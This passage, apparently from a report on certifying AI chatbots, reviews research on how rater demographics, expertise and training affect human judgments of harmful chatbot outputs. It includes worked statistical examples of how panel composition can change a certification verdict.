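Later work often starts from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), in which 641 Americans rated 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing. The raters also filled in questionnaires about their politics and beliefs, including one that measured racist attitudes, such as denying that racial inequality exists. Raters who held these attitudes more strongly found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Conservative raters also tended to find those posts less offensive, but they rated African American English as more toxic.

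Raters' race mattered much less than their racist attitudes. On a five-point scale, Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 for offensiveness, and White raters gave them 3.59. Squaring the correlation shows that racist attitudes account for about 26% of the variation in raters' average scores for these posts. The share for the gap between Black and White raters works out at about 1%, partly because only 13% of the sample was Black. A certifier who recruited Black raters to get people alert to racism would be relying on a weak proxy.

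Chatbot replies are closer to what a certifier would judge. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains judgments on 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, 104 Americans remained, each of whom had judged every conversation. The researchers had sought equal numbers from twelve combinations of age group and ethnicity, which makes groups easier to compare but means the pool does not mirror the American population. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made their overall judgment "unsafe". By that rule, 33% of all judgments were "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

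In one of these conversations, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied, "Great! I will be here when you return!" *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe. The reply would have passed a majority vote among the White raters but failed one among the Black raters. Homan and colleagues also analysed a larger set of 1,340 conversations, judged by 252 raters in the United States and India. The effect of ethnicity varied with the rater's gender and the severity of the harm. Some of their estimates rest on very few people, including ten Indigenous raters.

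When people outside a group disagreed with its members about whether a post about the group was toxic, the outsiders were more often the stricter side, according to *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025). The study used 6,822 machine-generated posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and LGBTQ+ people. Three members of the group concerned and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to that group, and the two sides disagreed in 27.5% of cases. Outsiders gave higher ratings than members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people. Outsiders had to guess how strangers would react, and the DIVE raters also thought images more harmful to others than to themselves.

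The 27.5% figure includes some disagreement unrelated to group membership, because two panels of three raters from the same group would also disagree about many posts. If every rater has a 30% chance of calling a particular post toxic, two panels of three that vote by majority will reach different verdicts 34% of the time. The direction of the differences is better evidence that membership matters, because random disagreement would have made outsiders stricter about as often as more lenient.

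*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) used about 136,000 labels from some 8,500 raters to compare raters who had a given characteristic with those who did not, separately for each target of hate. The difference was statistically significant for 900 of the 1,950 combinations of characteristic and target. Most of these differences were mild, but transgender women, for example, were far more likely than other raters to see hate in posts about gay people. Teenagers and young adults generally labelled less content as hateful than older raters did.

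Giorgi and colleagues also tested whether people were more sensitive to hate against their own group. They found significant differences for 16 of the 29 characteristics they could test, with members stricter than non-members in ten cases and more lenient in six. In most of these cases, at most five in eight disagreements between members and non-members went in the same direction. The posts had no agreed correct labels, so we can't tell from these results which group judged better.

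### Evidence that demographics explain little

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). The requests were written by a language model and selected to include many borderline cases. The study also collected ten demographic facts about each rater and 21 psychological measures, covering values, moral outlook and empathy. Together, these traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings. This rose to 6.9% when the analysis included interactions between traits, so that education, for example, could matter more for people with certain values. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27.3%.

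Within that small share, raters who had experienced toxic behaviour online or used social media often gave higher scores. Raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower scores. The statistical procedure did not select race as a useful predictor.

Li and colleagues point out that their design limits how much rater traits could explain, because most of the variation comes from the requests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* by looking only at disagreement among people who rated the same item. Across three datasets, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of this disagreement, and in DICES none explained more than 1.7%. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and pairs of raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from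 different groups.

Some of the group differences in earlier research may also have been statistical artefacts. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four large collections of ratings of offensive, toxic or hateful text. Their method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, and they counted an effect only if its 90% interval excluded zero. By that standard, no characteristic of the raters had a main effect (an average effect across all the texts) in the offensiveness ratings, which came from 262 people, or in the hate speech ratings.

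An earlier analysis of the same offensiveness ratings had found demographic differences. Maurer and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because they gave each rater an individual baseline for strictness. Each person had rated about 50 comments, so without baselines, a few unusually strict women would contribute hundreds of high ratings, and their personal habits could look like a difference between women and men. The baselines account for the fact that those ratings come from only a few people.

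The other two collections gave a different result. In one, raters who placed great moral importance on protecting vulnerable people gave higher toxicity ratings in both halves of the sample. In the other, the main effects that held up were raters' views on whether a particular comment should stay online and whether they minded seeing it, but those views are so close to a toxicity judgment that they hardly explain it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, also reports that demographic effects depend on the task and that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does.

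### Can anyone attribute the split to groups?

Raters can split into two camps over an item without those camps matching any social group. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) studies *polarization*, in which ratings cluster around two or more separate points on the scale instead of spreading around one. If women all rate a comment near 5 and men all rate it near 1, the ratings are polarized overall but not within each gender, so gender accounts for the split.

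For each comment, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos searched for any group of at least three raters whose ratings were not polarized, whether or not the group had a name. In two datasets with about five raters per comment, some comments had no such group. They call this inherent polarization, but acknowledge that it may reflect how few people rated each comment. In DICES they always found an unpolarized group, which was almost guaranteed because raters chose among "yes", "no" and "unsure", and at least three of any seven raters must then give the same answer. The members of such a group may have nothing in common except their answer.

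The study's other test is more useful to a certifier. It compares polarization within real groups, such as women or Black raters, with polarization in random groups of the same size. Race and gender were significantly associated with polarization in several of the datasets. However, most of the DICES estimates were between −0.1 and 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the estimate for Black raters was −0.043 in one part of DICES and 0.091 in the other. The largest value, 0.53 for transgender raters of online comments, is based on only 31 observations. The study therefore supports the view that groups contribute to polarization, but gives little reason to expect the same contribution in a new set of items.

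### How a small effect can change a verdict

Suppose that patients under 40 have a 40% chance of calling one of the medicine chatbot's answers harmful, and older patients have a 30% chance. If the certifier asks one patient from each group, the two will give the same verdict 54% of the time. The younger patient will be stricter 28% of the time, and the older patient 18%. Age would explain only about 1% of the variation in individual verdicts.

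With 400 patients from each group, the gap between the group averages would still be about ten points, but its typical sampling error would be only 3.4 points. As Wang and colleagues explain, a person's rating consists of a baseline for the item, a shift associated with the person's group, and an individual remainder. Averaging over *n* people divides the variance of the remainder by *n* but leaves the group's shift unchanged, so the shift becomes easier to distinguish from the noise.

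The same reasoning explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Sap and colleagues related beliefs to each rater's average over five similar posts, and averaging removed some of the noise. Li and colleagues explained single ratings of very different requests. The 26% from one study and the 2.3% from the other are therefore not comparable estimates of how much raters' characteristics matter.

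Opposite effects can also cancel out. Older patients might flag half of the chatbot's slangy answers and a fifth of its condescending ones, while younger patients do the reverse. In a sample with ten answers of each kind, both groups would flag 35% overall, and an analysis of average effects would find that age makes no difference. But a mostly condescending chatbot would do much worse with a young panel. Real ratings contain such reversals. In the hate speech data that Maurer and colleagues examined, older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones if they were conservative and higher ratings if they were liberal. In ModelCitizens, outsiders were stricter than group members about some groups and more lenient about another.

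Even when groups of raters differ widely on an item, most of the disagreement is within the groups. In the lynching conversation, nine of the 25 White raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black raters. Two randomly chosen White raters would agree on whether it was unsafe 52% of the time, two Black raters 56%, and one of each 45%. Race explains about 11% of the variation in these 48 people's judgments, even though Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate how far groups can differ.

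### From a group to one person

The *ecological fallacy* is inferring what one person thinks from the average of their group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of African American English. White raters may be more likely on average to call it toxic, but that does not mean every White rater is.

They then tested how much knowing a rater's group helps to predict their verdicts when their other ratings are already known. Using ratings by 5,002 participants in Kumar and colleagues' study of online comments, they trained a language model to predict each rater's verdict on comments the rater had not yet seen. The basic version had a separate component for each person, trained on that person's other ratings. A second version also had a component for each age group, gender, level of education or sexual orientation. A third had the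 same extra components, but with raters assigned to groups at random.

The real groups gave no significant improvement over random groups or no groups. For women, for example, the accuracy score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. Improvement was hard to show because someone's earlier ratings already reflect whatever influence their background has. The test also left out race, and the comments were not chosen to concern the groups being compared. For certifiers, the result does support using a panel's past ratings, when available, rather than demographic details to judge how strict its members are.

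The fallacy also matters for recruitment. A certifier might add one Black member to a panel to include "the Black view" of a reply such as the one about the lynching tree. If the certifier had picked that member at random from the Black DICES raters, there would have been a 30% chance of getting someone who did not call that reply unsafe. A single member can contribute an observation that nobody else would make, but estimating how a group would vote requires many people.

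### When composition decides the result

Niu and colleagues (2025) report detection rates of 39.1% for Asian raters and 28.7% for White raters. As a hypothetical example, suppose these were the shares of each group's ratings that called a system's outputs unsafe, and that a certifier failed any system for which more than a third of ratings were "unsafe". The system would pass with an all-White panel but fail with an all-Asian one.

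If everyone on a mixed panel rates the same number of outputs, the expected share of "unsafe" ratings is 28.7 + 10.4*p* per cent, where *p* is the proportion of Asian members. It reaches one third when *p* is about 45%. A panel of five Asian and seven White raters would therefore pass the system with 33.0%, while a panel of six and six would fail it with 33.9%, so replacing one member would change the verdict. In the evenly divided panel, ethnicity would explain only about 1.2% of the variation in individual ratings, less than the highest figure for any demographic characteristic in DICES.

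The example depends heavily on where the limit lies. If the limit were 25% or 45%, the mix of these two groups would not change the verdict. The mix of raters matters most for systems near the limit, as does disagreement over borderline answers.

A detection rate may also mean the share of truly harmful outputs that raters noticed, rather than the share of all outputs that they called unsafe. The higher figure would then indicate better judgment as well as greater strictness. Neither figure would predict the ratings of a system whose outputs are mostly harmless. The gap also might not hold for other material, or for Asian and White raters recruited differently.

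The calculation also treats everyone in a group as equally strict. If individual rates within each group instead had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the averages of twelve-person panels would have a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. About one all-White panel in seven would then fail the system, and about one all-Asian panel in eleven would pass it. Panels balanced perfectly by ethnicity would still reach different verdicts.

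### Who should be on the panel?

One option is to recruit a representative sample of the adult population, or of the people who will use the system. The certifier can then estimate what share of that group would find the system's outputs harmful. Random selection also makes it harder for a company or a campaign group to fill the panel with sympathetic people. The certifier still has to decide whom the panel should represent. A medicine chatbot's users are probably older and more often ill than the general public, so a panel representative of the public would under-represent the people who depend on the chatbot's advice.

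A representative panel also lets a majority outvote the people a harm affects most. In the deliberately balanced DICES pool, 61 of 104 raters (59%) called the lynching reply unsafe. If one panel member in eight were Black and the rest White, and each group voted as it did in DICES, only about 40% would call the reply unsafe, and a majority rule would pass it.

Suvarna and colleagues argue that ratings by members of the targeted group should be the standard for toxicity. Members may recognise a coded insult that outsiders miss, and they know better how such remarks affect them. More narrowly, Maurer and colleagues suggest collecting more ratings from women of different backgrounds for texts that contain slurs aimed at women, and leaving uncontroversial items to a general panel.

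Giving more weight to people exposed to a harm does not always make a panel more cautious. In ModelCitizens, it would have reduced the number of posts labelled toxic for several groups, because members of those groups were more lenient than outsiders. That reduction supports the policy if outsiders were imagining offence that members do not feel, but counts against it if members have become used to treatment that still harms them. Toxicity ratings alone are not enough to tell which is the case.

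Exposure also differs from demographic identity. The patients most at risk from a medicine chatbot include those who take several drugs, are pregnant or read English with difficulty. A certifier can ask about these circumstances directly instead of inferring them from ethnicity or age. Li and colleagues' findings give this approach some support, since experience of online toxicity was among the strongest predictors of their raters' scores. Selecting raters by their beliefs would be harder to defend, even though beliefs predicted ratings better than race did in Sap and colleagues' experiment, because a certifier that admitted only people who think offensive speech is harmful would decide much of the verdict in advance.

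Giving some raters extra weight also increases the random error in the panel's average. Suppose that two of twelve panel members are pregnant, and the certifier gives their ratings half of the total weight. The average then has about as much random error as one from fewer than seven equally weighted people. Recruiting more pregnant patients avoids this, and it also lets the certifier see how much they disagree among themselves.

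Some certifiers might calculate a result for each group and require the system to pass with all of them. No group can then be outvoted, but the system has more chances to fail by chance. If an acceptable chatbot has a 10% chance of failing with each group because of random variation, and the results are independent, it has a 41% chance of failing with at least one of five. To reduce that risk, the certifier would have to use larger groups or demand stronger evidence before failing a system on one group's ratings.

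Groups may give different scores even when they perceive the same harm, because people use rating scales differently, as Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. The Rasch model can adjust for this by estimating raters' strictness separately from the severity of the items. Mishra and colleagues instead measure whether a rater gives higher scores to more severe items and separates harmful items from safe ones. They propose using this measure to select responsive raters from every group, which would keep the panel diverse without including people whose scores provide little information.

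But their measure needs a reference for what counts as severe, and they use either the verdicts of trained raters who follow written guidelines or the scores of the other lay raters. Selecting raters this way favours people who already agree with the guidelines or with the majority, so it could remove the patient who notices a harm that everyone else has missed. A certifier could limit that risk by calculating the reference separately within each group, though a small group's reference would be noisy.

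A certifier has to choose the panel's composition before any ratings come in and use the same composition for every applicant. Otherwise, a company whose chatbot narrowly failed could ask for a "more representative" panel, and a critic of a chatbot that narrowly passed could ask for a panel of people "closer to the harm". Both requests would sound reasonable, and in the example with twelve raters, replacing one person in response to either could reverse the verdict.

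## Do experts judge harm more reliably?

A certifier that distrusts patients' ratings would probably hire doctors instead. This would help only if doctors agree with one another more than patients do, or notice harms that patients miss. Experts also disagree about harm, sometimes as much as lay raters do, though researchers often assume that expertise brings agreement. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, for example, lists the use of inexpert crowdworkers as a threat to label reliability. Experts have a clearer advantage with errors that take specialist knowledge to recognise.

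### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate chatbot responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The messages covered conditions from ADHD to psychosis and varied in severity and directness. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 messages, for a total of 360 responses. The psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, empathy, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits and recommended professional help. They first spent 90 minutes on calibration training, in which they went through the scales and discussed practice ratings.

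The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on every factor. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.186 for severity of harm. Averaging their scores raised these figures, but none exceeded 0.556. Across all factors, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.147, which is at the bottom of the range for lay raters judging online comments and generated images.

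The responses being rated partly explain the psychiatrists' low agreement. The three psychiatrists' average severity scores were 4.32, 3.94 and 4.73, where 5 meant no foreseeable harm, so they evidently considered most of the responses nearly harmless. Both ICC and alpha fall when items are nearly alike. Lay raters might have agreed no better on the same responses, so the figures don't show that psychiatrists are less reliable than crowdworkers.

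The psychiatrists applied very different standards to boundaries, so uniform material does not explain those scores. Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 3.82, B's averaged 3.54 and C's averaged 2.13. C scored 332 of the 360 responses as 2, including 163 of the 170 that A scored as 4. If a certifier required an average of at least 3, the responses would pass on A's or B's scores and fail on C's.

Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. Alpha can also be negative when some raters are consistently stricter than others. For example, if one rater always gives 4 and another always gives 2, alpha is close to −1. The small but positive ICC for boundaries fits this explanation better.

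Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist about their ratings. C had given high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. They also had different priorities. A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. B worried about safe but cold replies that would make a person close the chat and not try again. C stressed that a response suited to one cultural community might be completely wrong for another.

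Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have helped, because someone would have had to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. That seems too pessimistic for boundaries, because the rubric itself was unclear.

Under the rubric, a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role, and a 2 meant that the response had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. A response that had no disclaimer but did not overstep fitted neither description. A certifier can close this gap by deciding in advance whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI, so at least this disagreement was probably avoidable.

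Disagreement over suicide would be harder to remove. For each response, the researchers measured how far the three scores lay, on average, from their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The psychiatrists differed most over responses that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602) or support suicidal thoughts (0.598), and least over ADHD (0.461). These differences are modest, but seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm, where a wrong verdict could lead to a death. Lay raters of online comments, by contrast, tended to agree more about the most severe material.

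The psychiatrists said such responses are hard to judge because reassurance might comfort someone today and delay treatment for years, and because the same words might help one patient and harm another. Each psychiatrist therefore had to imagine the user, and they may have imagined different people. Judging the responses also depends on judging suicide risk, and Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted that risk only marginally better than chance.

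Three raters are too few to show how much psychiatrists disagree in general, and all three trained in the United States. Each rated every response only once, so the study cannot separate lasting differences in philosophy from ordinary inconsistency. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and want other expert panels to repeat the work.

### Six clinicians with a more specific checklist

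Experts can agree much more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of them at risk of suicide. Three clinicians judged each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. Their form broke these into 30 items about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. Alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases.

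The checklist already answered the question that divided the psychiatrists. A chatbot that failed to remind users that it was an AI received "suboptimal but low potential for harm" on that point, so clinicians only had to check whether the reminder was there, not judge how important it was.

Other differences also made agreement more likely. The conversations varied more in quality, with 31% of ratings in the best category and 24% in the most harmful one. The clinicians received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. They and the researchers all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, so the clinicians may have shared habits that clinicians elsewhere do not. Still, in 27.5% of the disagreements between two clinicians, one chose the best rating and the other the most harmful.

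Agreement on a checklist also does not show that the checklist is a valid measure of harm. Clinicians can agree that a chatbot gave no crisis number without knowing how often that omission leads to harm. Checklists still have an advantage for certifiers, because applicants can see which requirement their chatbot failed.

Clinicians do not always agree so closely. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning individual chatbot messages were, and their ratings correlated at only 0.49 with an automated judge's. The paper still describes the judge as at least as reliable as an independent clinician, which suggests that the clinicians did not agree much better with one another.

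### When both groups judge the same material

The fairest comparisons give lay raters and experts the same items. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) used comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties. Crowdworkers had to distinguish hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. When an initial group answered a single yes-or-no question, their agreement was only 0.175 (Fleiss' kappa). The researchers then asked new raters two separate questions, whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Alpha for the resulting labels was between 0.43 and 0.49.

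An independent expert judged 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. They agreed on 96.3% of the 81 comments that the crowd had labelled unanimously and 71.8% of the 39 on which it had split. The expert called 36 comments hostile and the crowd majority called 38 hostile, so their 14 disagreements almost cancelled out. A pass mark based on the share of hostile comments would nearly always have led to the same result with the expert's labels as with the crowd's.

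This is good evidence that a lay majority can stand in for an expert on this kind of harm, but it relies on one expert, and a second might have disagreed with both the first and the crowd. The crowd was also selected, since the researchers dropped two of the eight recruits, one who failed attention checks and another who rarely agreed with the rest about negative portrayal.

An earlier comparison was less favourable to lay raters. *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) compared crowdworkers with feminist and anti-racism activists on 6,909 tweets. Kappa between the activists and the crowd majority was 0.34, but 0.70 on tweets where the crowdworkers were unanimous. The crowd majority labelled 26.3% of the tweets racist, sexist or both, while the activists labelled 15.2%. If the tweets had been a chatbot's answers, and certification allowed at most 25% to be labelled this way,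 the chatbot would have failed on the crowd's labels and passed on the activists'.

Waseem treated the activists as a single rater to protect their privacy, so their agreement with one another is unknown. They could also skip tweets they were unsure about, while the crowdworkers had to label every tweet they saw. The study therefore shows that the two groups applied different standards, but not that the activists were more consistent.

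For harms like sexist speech, choosing the experts also means choosing a point of view. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) reports that the political leanings, personalities and sexist attitudes of 109 crowdworkers affected how often they agreed with experts about sexist tweets. A certifier that measures lay raters' accuracy against such experts will partly measure how similar the raters' outlooks are to the experts'.

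Fact-checking depends more on knowledge, but professionals still disagree. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged. All three agreed on the verdict for 49.3% of the articles, and each gave a different verdict for 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. Their numerical accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, with 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones.

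The researchers also recruited 1,128 Americans, who read only the headlines and opening lines. When lay readers knew each article's publisher, the average rating of a politically balanced group of 22 correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. Individual fact-checkers correlated with each other at 0.62, but an average of three people is more stable than one person's ratings, so it is easier to match. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the others at 0.62, that person's ratings would correlate with their average at about 0.72. By this standard, 22 lay readers did almost as well as one extra fact-checker, which is impressive given that they did no research.

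The crowd did best on articles on which the fact-checkers all agreed. Given one true and one untrue article of this kind, it rated the true one higher at least 90% of the time, compared with 74 to 78% for articles on which the fact-checkers disagreed. Letting lay raters look things up would not necessarily improve their judgments. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that searching can make false articles seem more believable.

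### Harms that take specialist knowledge to see

People recognise an insult or an exclusion mainly through their values and lived experience. A patient may know better than a doctor how a condescending answer feels to someone who is ill. But people need technical knowledge to recognise a wrong dose, a dangerous mixture of chemicals or a security flaw. For example, a chatbot might write code that inserts whatever a website visitor types directly into a database command. The website works normally when a lay rater tries it, but an attacker could use the flaw to read private records.

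Some medical studies have measured how often lay people miss such errors. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge whether each of fifteen chatbot answers about common symptoms was accurate. Five of the answers were inaccurate, and the table shows how participants judged those five.

| Inaccurate answer about | Rejected as inaccurate | Neutral | Accepted as accurate |
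|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 31.3% | 27.0% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 41.7% | 22.6% | 35.7% |
| Rash | 58.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Child with high fever | 71.3% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% |

If a certifier failed an answer only when more than half of the participants rejected it, the bad advice about chest pain and headache would pass. If it applied the same rule but excluded neutral opinions, all five inaccurate answers would fail and all ten accurate ones would pass, although only 54% of those with an opinion rejected the headache answer. A large lay panel can therefore help identify medical errors even when many of its members miss them.

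Smaller panels are riskier. If a certifier drew three people at random from participants like these, there would be a 20% chance that none rejected the chest pain answer. With twelve people, that chance would fall below 1%. A certifier could therefore send a doctor any answer that at least one of the twelve rejected. But participants also rejected accurate answers between 3.5% and 29.6% of the time, so about three quarters of the accurate answers would go to the doctor too.

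These figures probably understate how often lay people miss specialist errors. Denecke and Gabarron decided themselves which answers were inaccurate, without a clinician's review, and the answers concerned everyday complaints. An interaction between two uncommon drugs would be harder to spot. Selecting patients who feel confident about health information might not help, since self-rated health literacy had no significant association with trust in the advice.

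In Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, physicians supplied the standard.

Four physicians graded a language model's answers to 150 patients' questions, and 44% were rated low in accuracy, usually because most of the physicians answered "maybe" or "no" when asked whether the answer was accurate. Across three experiments with a total of 300 lay participants, people found these low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as doctors' answers, and reported a strong tendency to follow the advice. Current chatbots make fewer errors than the model in this study, but that does not make the remaining errors easier to recognise.

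Patients may also value qualities that have little to do with safety. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers. In one study it covers, physicians rated a small number of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful. But physicians have biases too. Those in Shekar and colleagues' research rated AI answers significantly higher when they did not know the source.

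### Does expert disagreement excuse lay disagreement?

A defender of lay panels could argue that certifiers already rely on experts who disagree about harm, so they have no grounds for rejecting lay panels that disagree to a similar extent. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that replacing twelve patients with one psychiatrist would solve the problem, because the verdict on boundaries would have depended on whether the certifier hired expert A or expert C.

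But if both groups are unreliable, that is a reason to doubt both. If a chatbot fails certification because its panel was unusually strict, the company has the same problem even if a psychiatrist might have been just as strict.

Two unreliable sources also cannot confirm each other. Suppose that a patient's and a psychiatrist's ratings each have a reliability of 0.27, about the psychiatrists' overall ICC, and that their errors are random and independent. Even if both judge the same harm, their ratings will correlate at no more than 0.27. The certifier could not tell from such a weak correlation whether the patient was judging the right thing. Averaging the two ratings would raise reliability only to about 0.43, and if the patient judged tone while the psychiatrist judged clinical risk, the average would measure neither properly.

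The argument also assumes that experts who disagree about one question will disagree about every other. Psychiatrists who differ over disclaimers might all recognise a dose that is twice the safe limit. Jafari and colleagues' study offers little evidence either way. Agreement on correctness was low (ICC 0.204), but the psychiatrists' average scores were between 3.78 and 4.28, so there were probably few serious errors to find. A certifier would have to include known errors in the material to test its doctors, as it would to test its patients.

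Waseem suggests that experts concentrate on the items that amateurs disagree about. This would have worked well for the TikTok comments. The expert would have read only the 39 comments the crowd disagreed about, and the final labels would have matched the expert's own on 117 of the 120.

The same rule would fail for the painkiller answer that all twelve patients marked as safe, because no doctor would see it. To catch such answers, the certifier would have to send doctors every answer that mentions a drug, a dose or a diagnosis, however the patients voted. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, that would be nearly every answer.

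## Does training make raters more reliable?

A certifier could train the patients who rate answers instead of sending nearly every answer to a doctor. Training can greatly increase agreement among lay raters, especially when it gives them a detailed written standard. A short definition or more experience increases agreement much less. Training also changes what the ratings mean, because trained patients report whether an answer breaks rules that somebody else wrote rather than whether it seems harmful to them.

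### The same posts under three sets of instructions

Raters can give their own view (*descriptive rating*) or apply a written standard whether or not they agree with it (*prescriptive rating*). Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues proposed this distinction in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) and illustrated it with an experiment. They randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

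| Question | Guidance | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Use your own judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Röttger and colleagues found that raters given only a short definition agreed as poorly as raters asked for their own views, with no systematic difference in which posts the two groups disagreed on. They infer that people with little instruction fall back on their own opinions. Ross and colleagues similarly found that showing German raters Twitter's definition did not consistently increase agreement.

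Detailed guidelines greatly improved agreement between raters, and not simply because raters put more posts under one label. Chance agreement, calculated from the kappa formula as (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa), was 67% for the descriptive group, 68% for the group with the short definition and 71% for the group with detailed guidelines. Since it hardly changed, the raters with guidelines must have picked out mostly the same posts.

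A certifier has to choose between descriptive and prescriptive rating before collecting ratings, because disagreement means something different in each. In descriptive rating, patients give their own views, so a low kappa may only show that their views differ. In prescriptive rating, they apply a standard, so a low kappa shows that they misapplied the rules or that the rules were inadequate, and the certifier has to fix the problem. If the certifier asks "Is this answer harmful?", adds a paragraph of definitions and gets a kappa of 0.15, it won't know whether the patients held different views, misapplied the definitions or had inadequate definitions to work with.

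### When training changes the verdict

Training can also change how much content raters call harmful. Nkemelu and colleagues trained their eight Burmese raters in a 90-minute video call. The raters then labelled 100 posts a day for four days, and the trainer joined each pair's discussion after every batch, partly to stop partners from consistently making the same mistakes.

The eight raters' agreement rose from 68.75% to 93%, mostly because they marked fewer posts as hateful. They marked an average of 36 posts in 100 as hateful in the first batch and 6 in 100 in the second, after one round of discussion. The researchers had shuffled the posts, so the two batches were probably similar. If the posts had been a chatbot's answers and certification allowed at most 25% to be hateful, the chatbot would have failed on the first batch and passed on the second.

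The lower figure may be correct under the project's guidelines, which exclude attacks such as "The Burmese military is corrupt!" because the military is not a protected group. But a certifier that reported only the rise in agreement would hide that training had reversed the verdict.

Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) rose more clearly in *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025). Two annotators sorted messages from people seeking support into nine categories of psychological defence, and met after each of four practice rounds to review their disagreements. Kappa was 0.50, 0.43, 0.64 and 0.67 in the four rounds, and 0.64 when they went on to label all 200 conversations. The researchers revised the codebook after every round, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer categories. In the final stage, the annotators also saw labels suggested by a computer program,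 which could have made their answers more alike.

Other trained raters have agreed less. Hakimi and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.40 among trained annotators of TikTok comments, and the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses still agreed poorly after their calibration session.

### Frame-of-reference training

Psychologists have studied rater training for decades, mainly to help managers and assessors score people's performance at work. One early method, *rater error training*, warned raters about common mistakes, such as leniency or letting one good impression raise every score. But this training can replace one bias with another. For example, raters warned about leniency may score everyone too low. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamovlis, 1990) cites earlier evidence of this problem.

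*Frame-of-reference training*, which John Bernardin and Ronald Buckley proposed in 1981, instead tries to give all raters the same idea of what each score means. Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, describe a 45-minute version for people who score managers in a workplace exercise:

1. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality and the points on its scale.
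2. The trainer describes behaviour that would earn a high, middling or low score.
3. The trainees watch a practice video and score it.
4. They write their scores on a whiteboard and discuss them.
5. The trainer tells them what score the manager should have received on each quality, and why.

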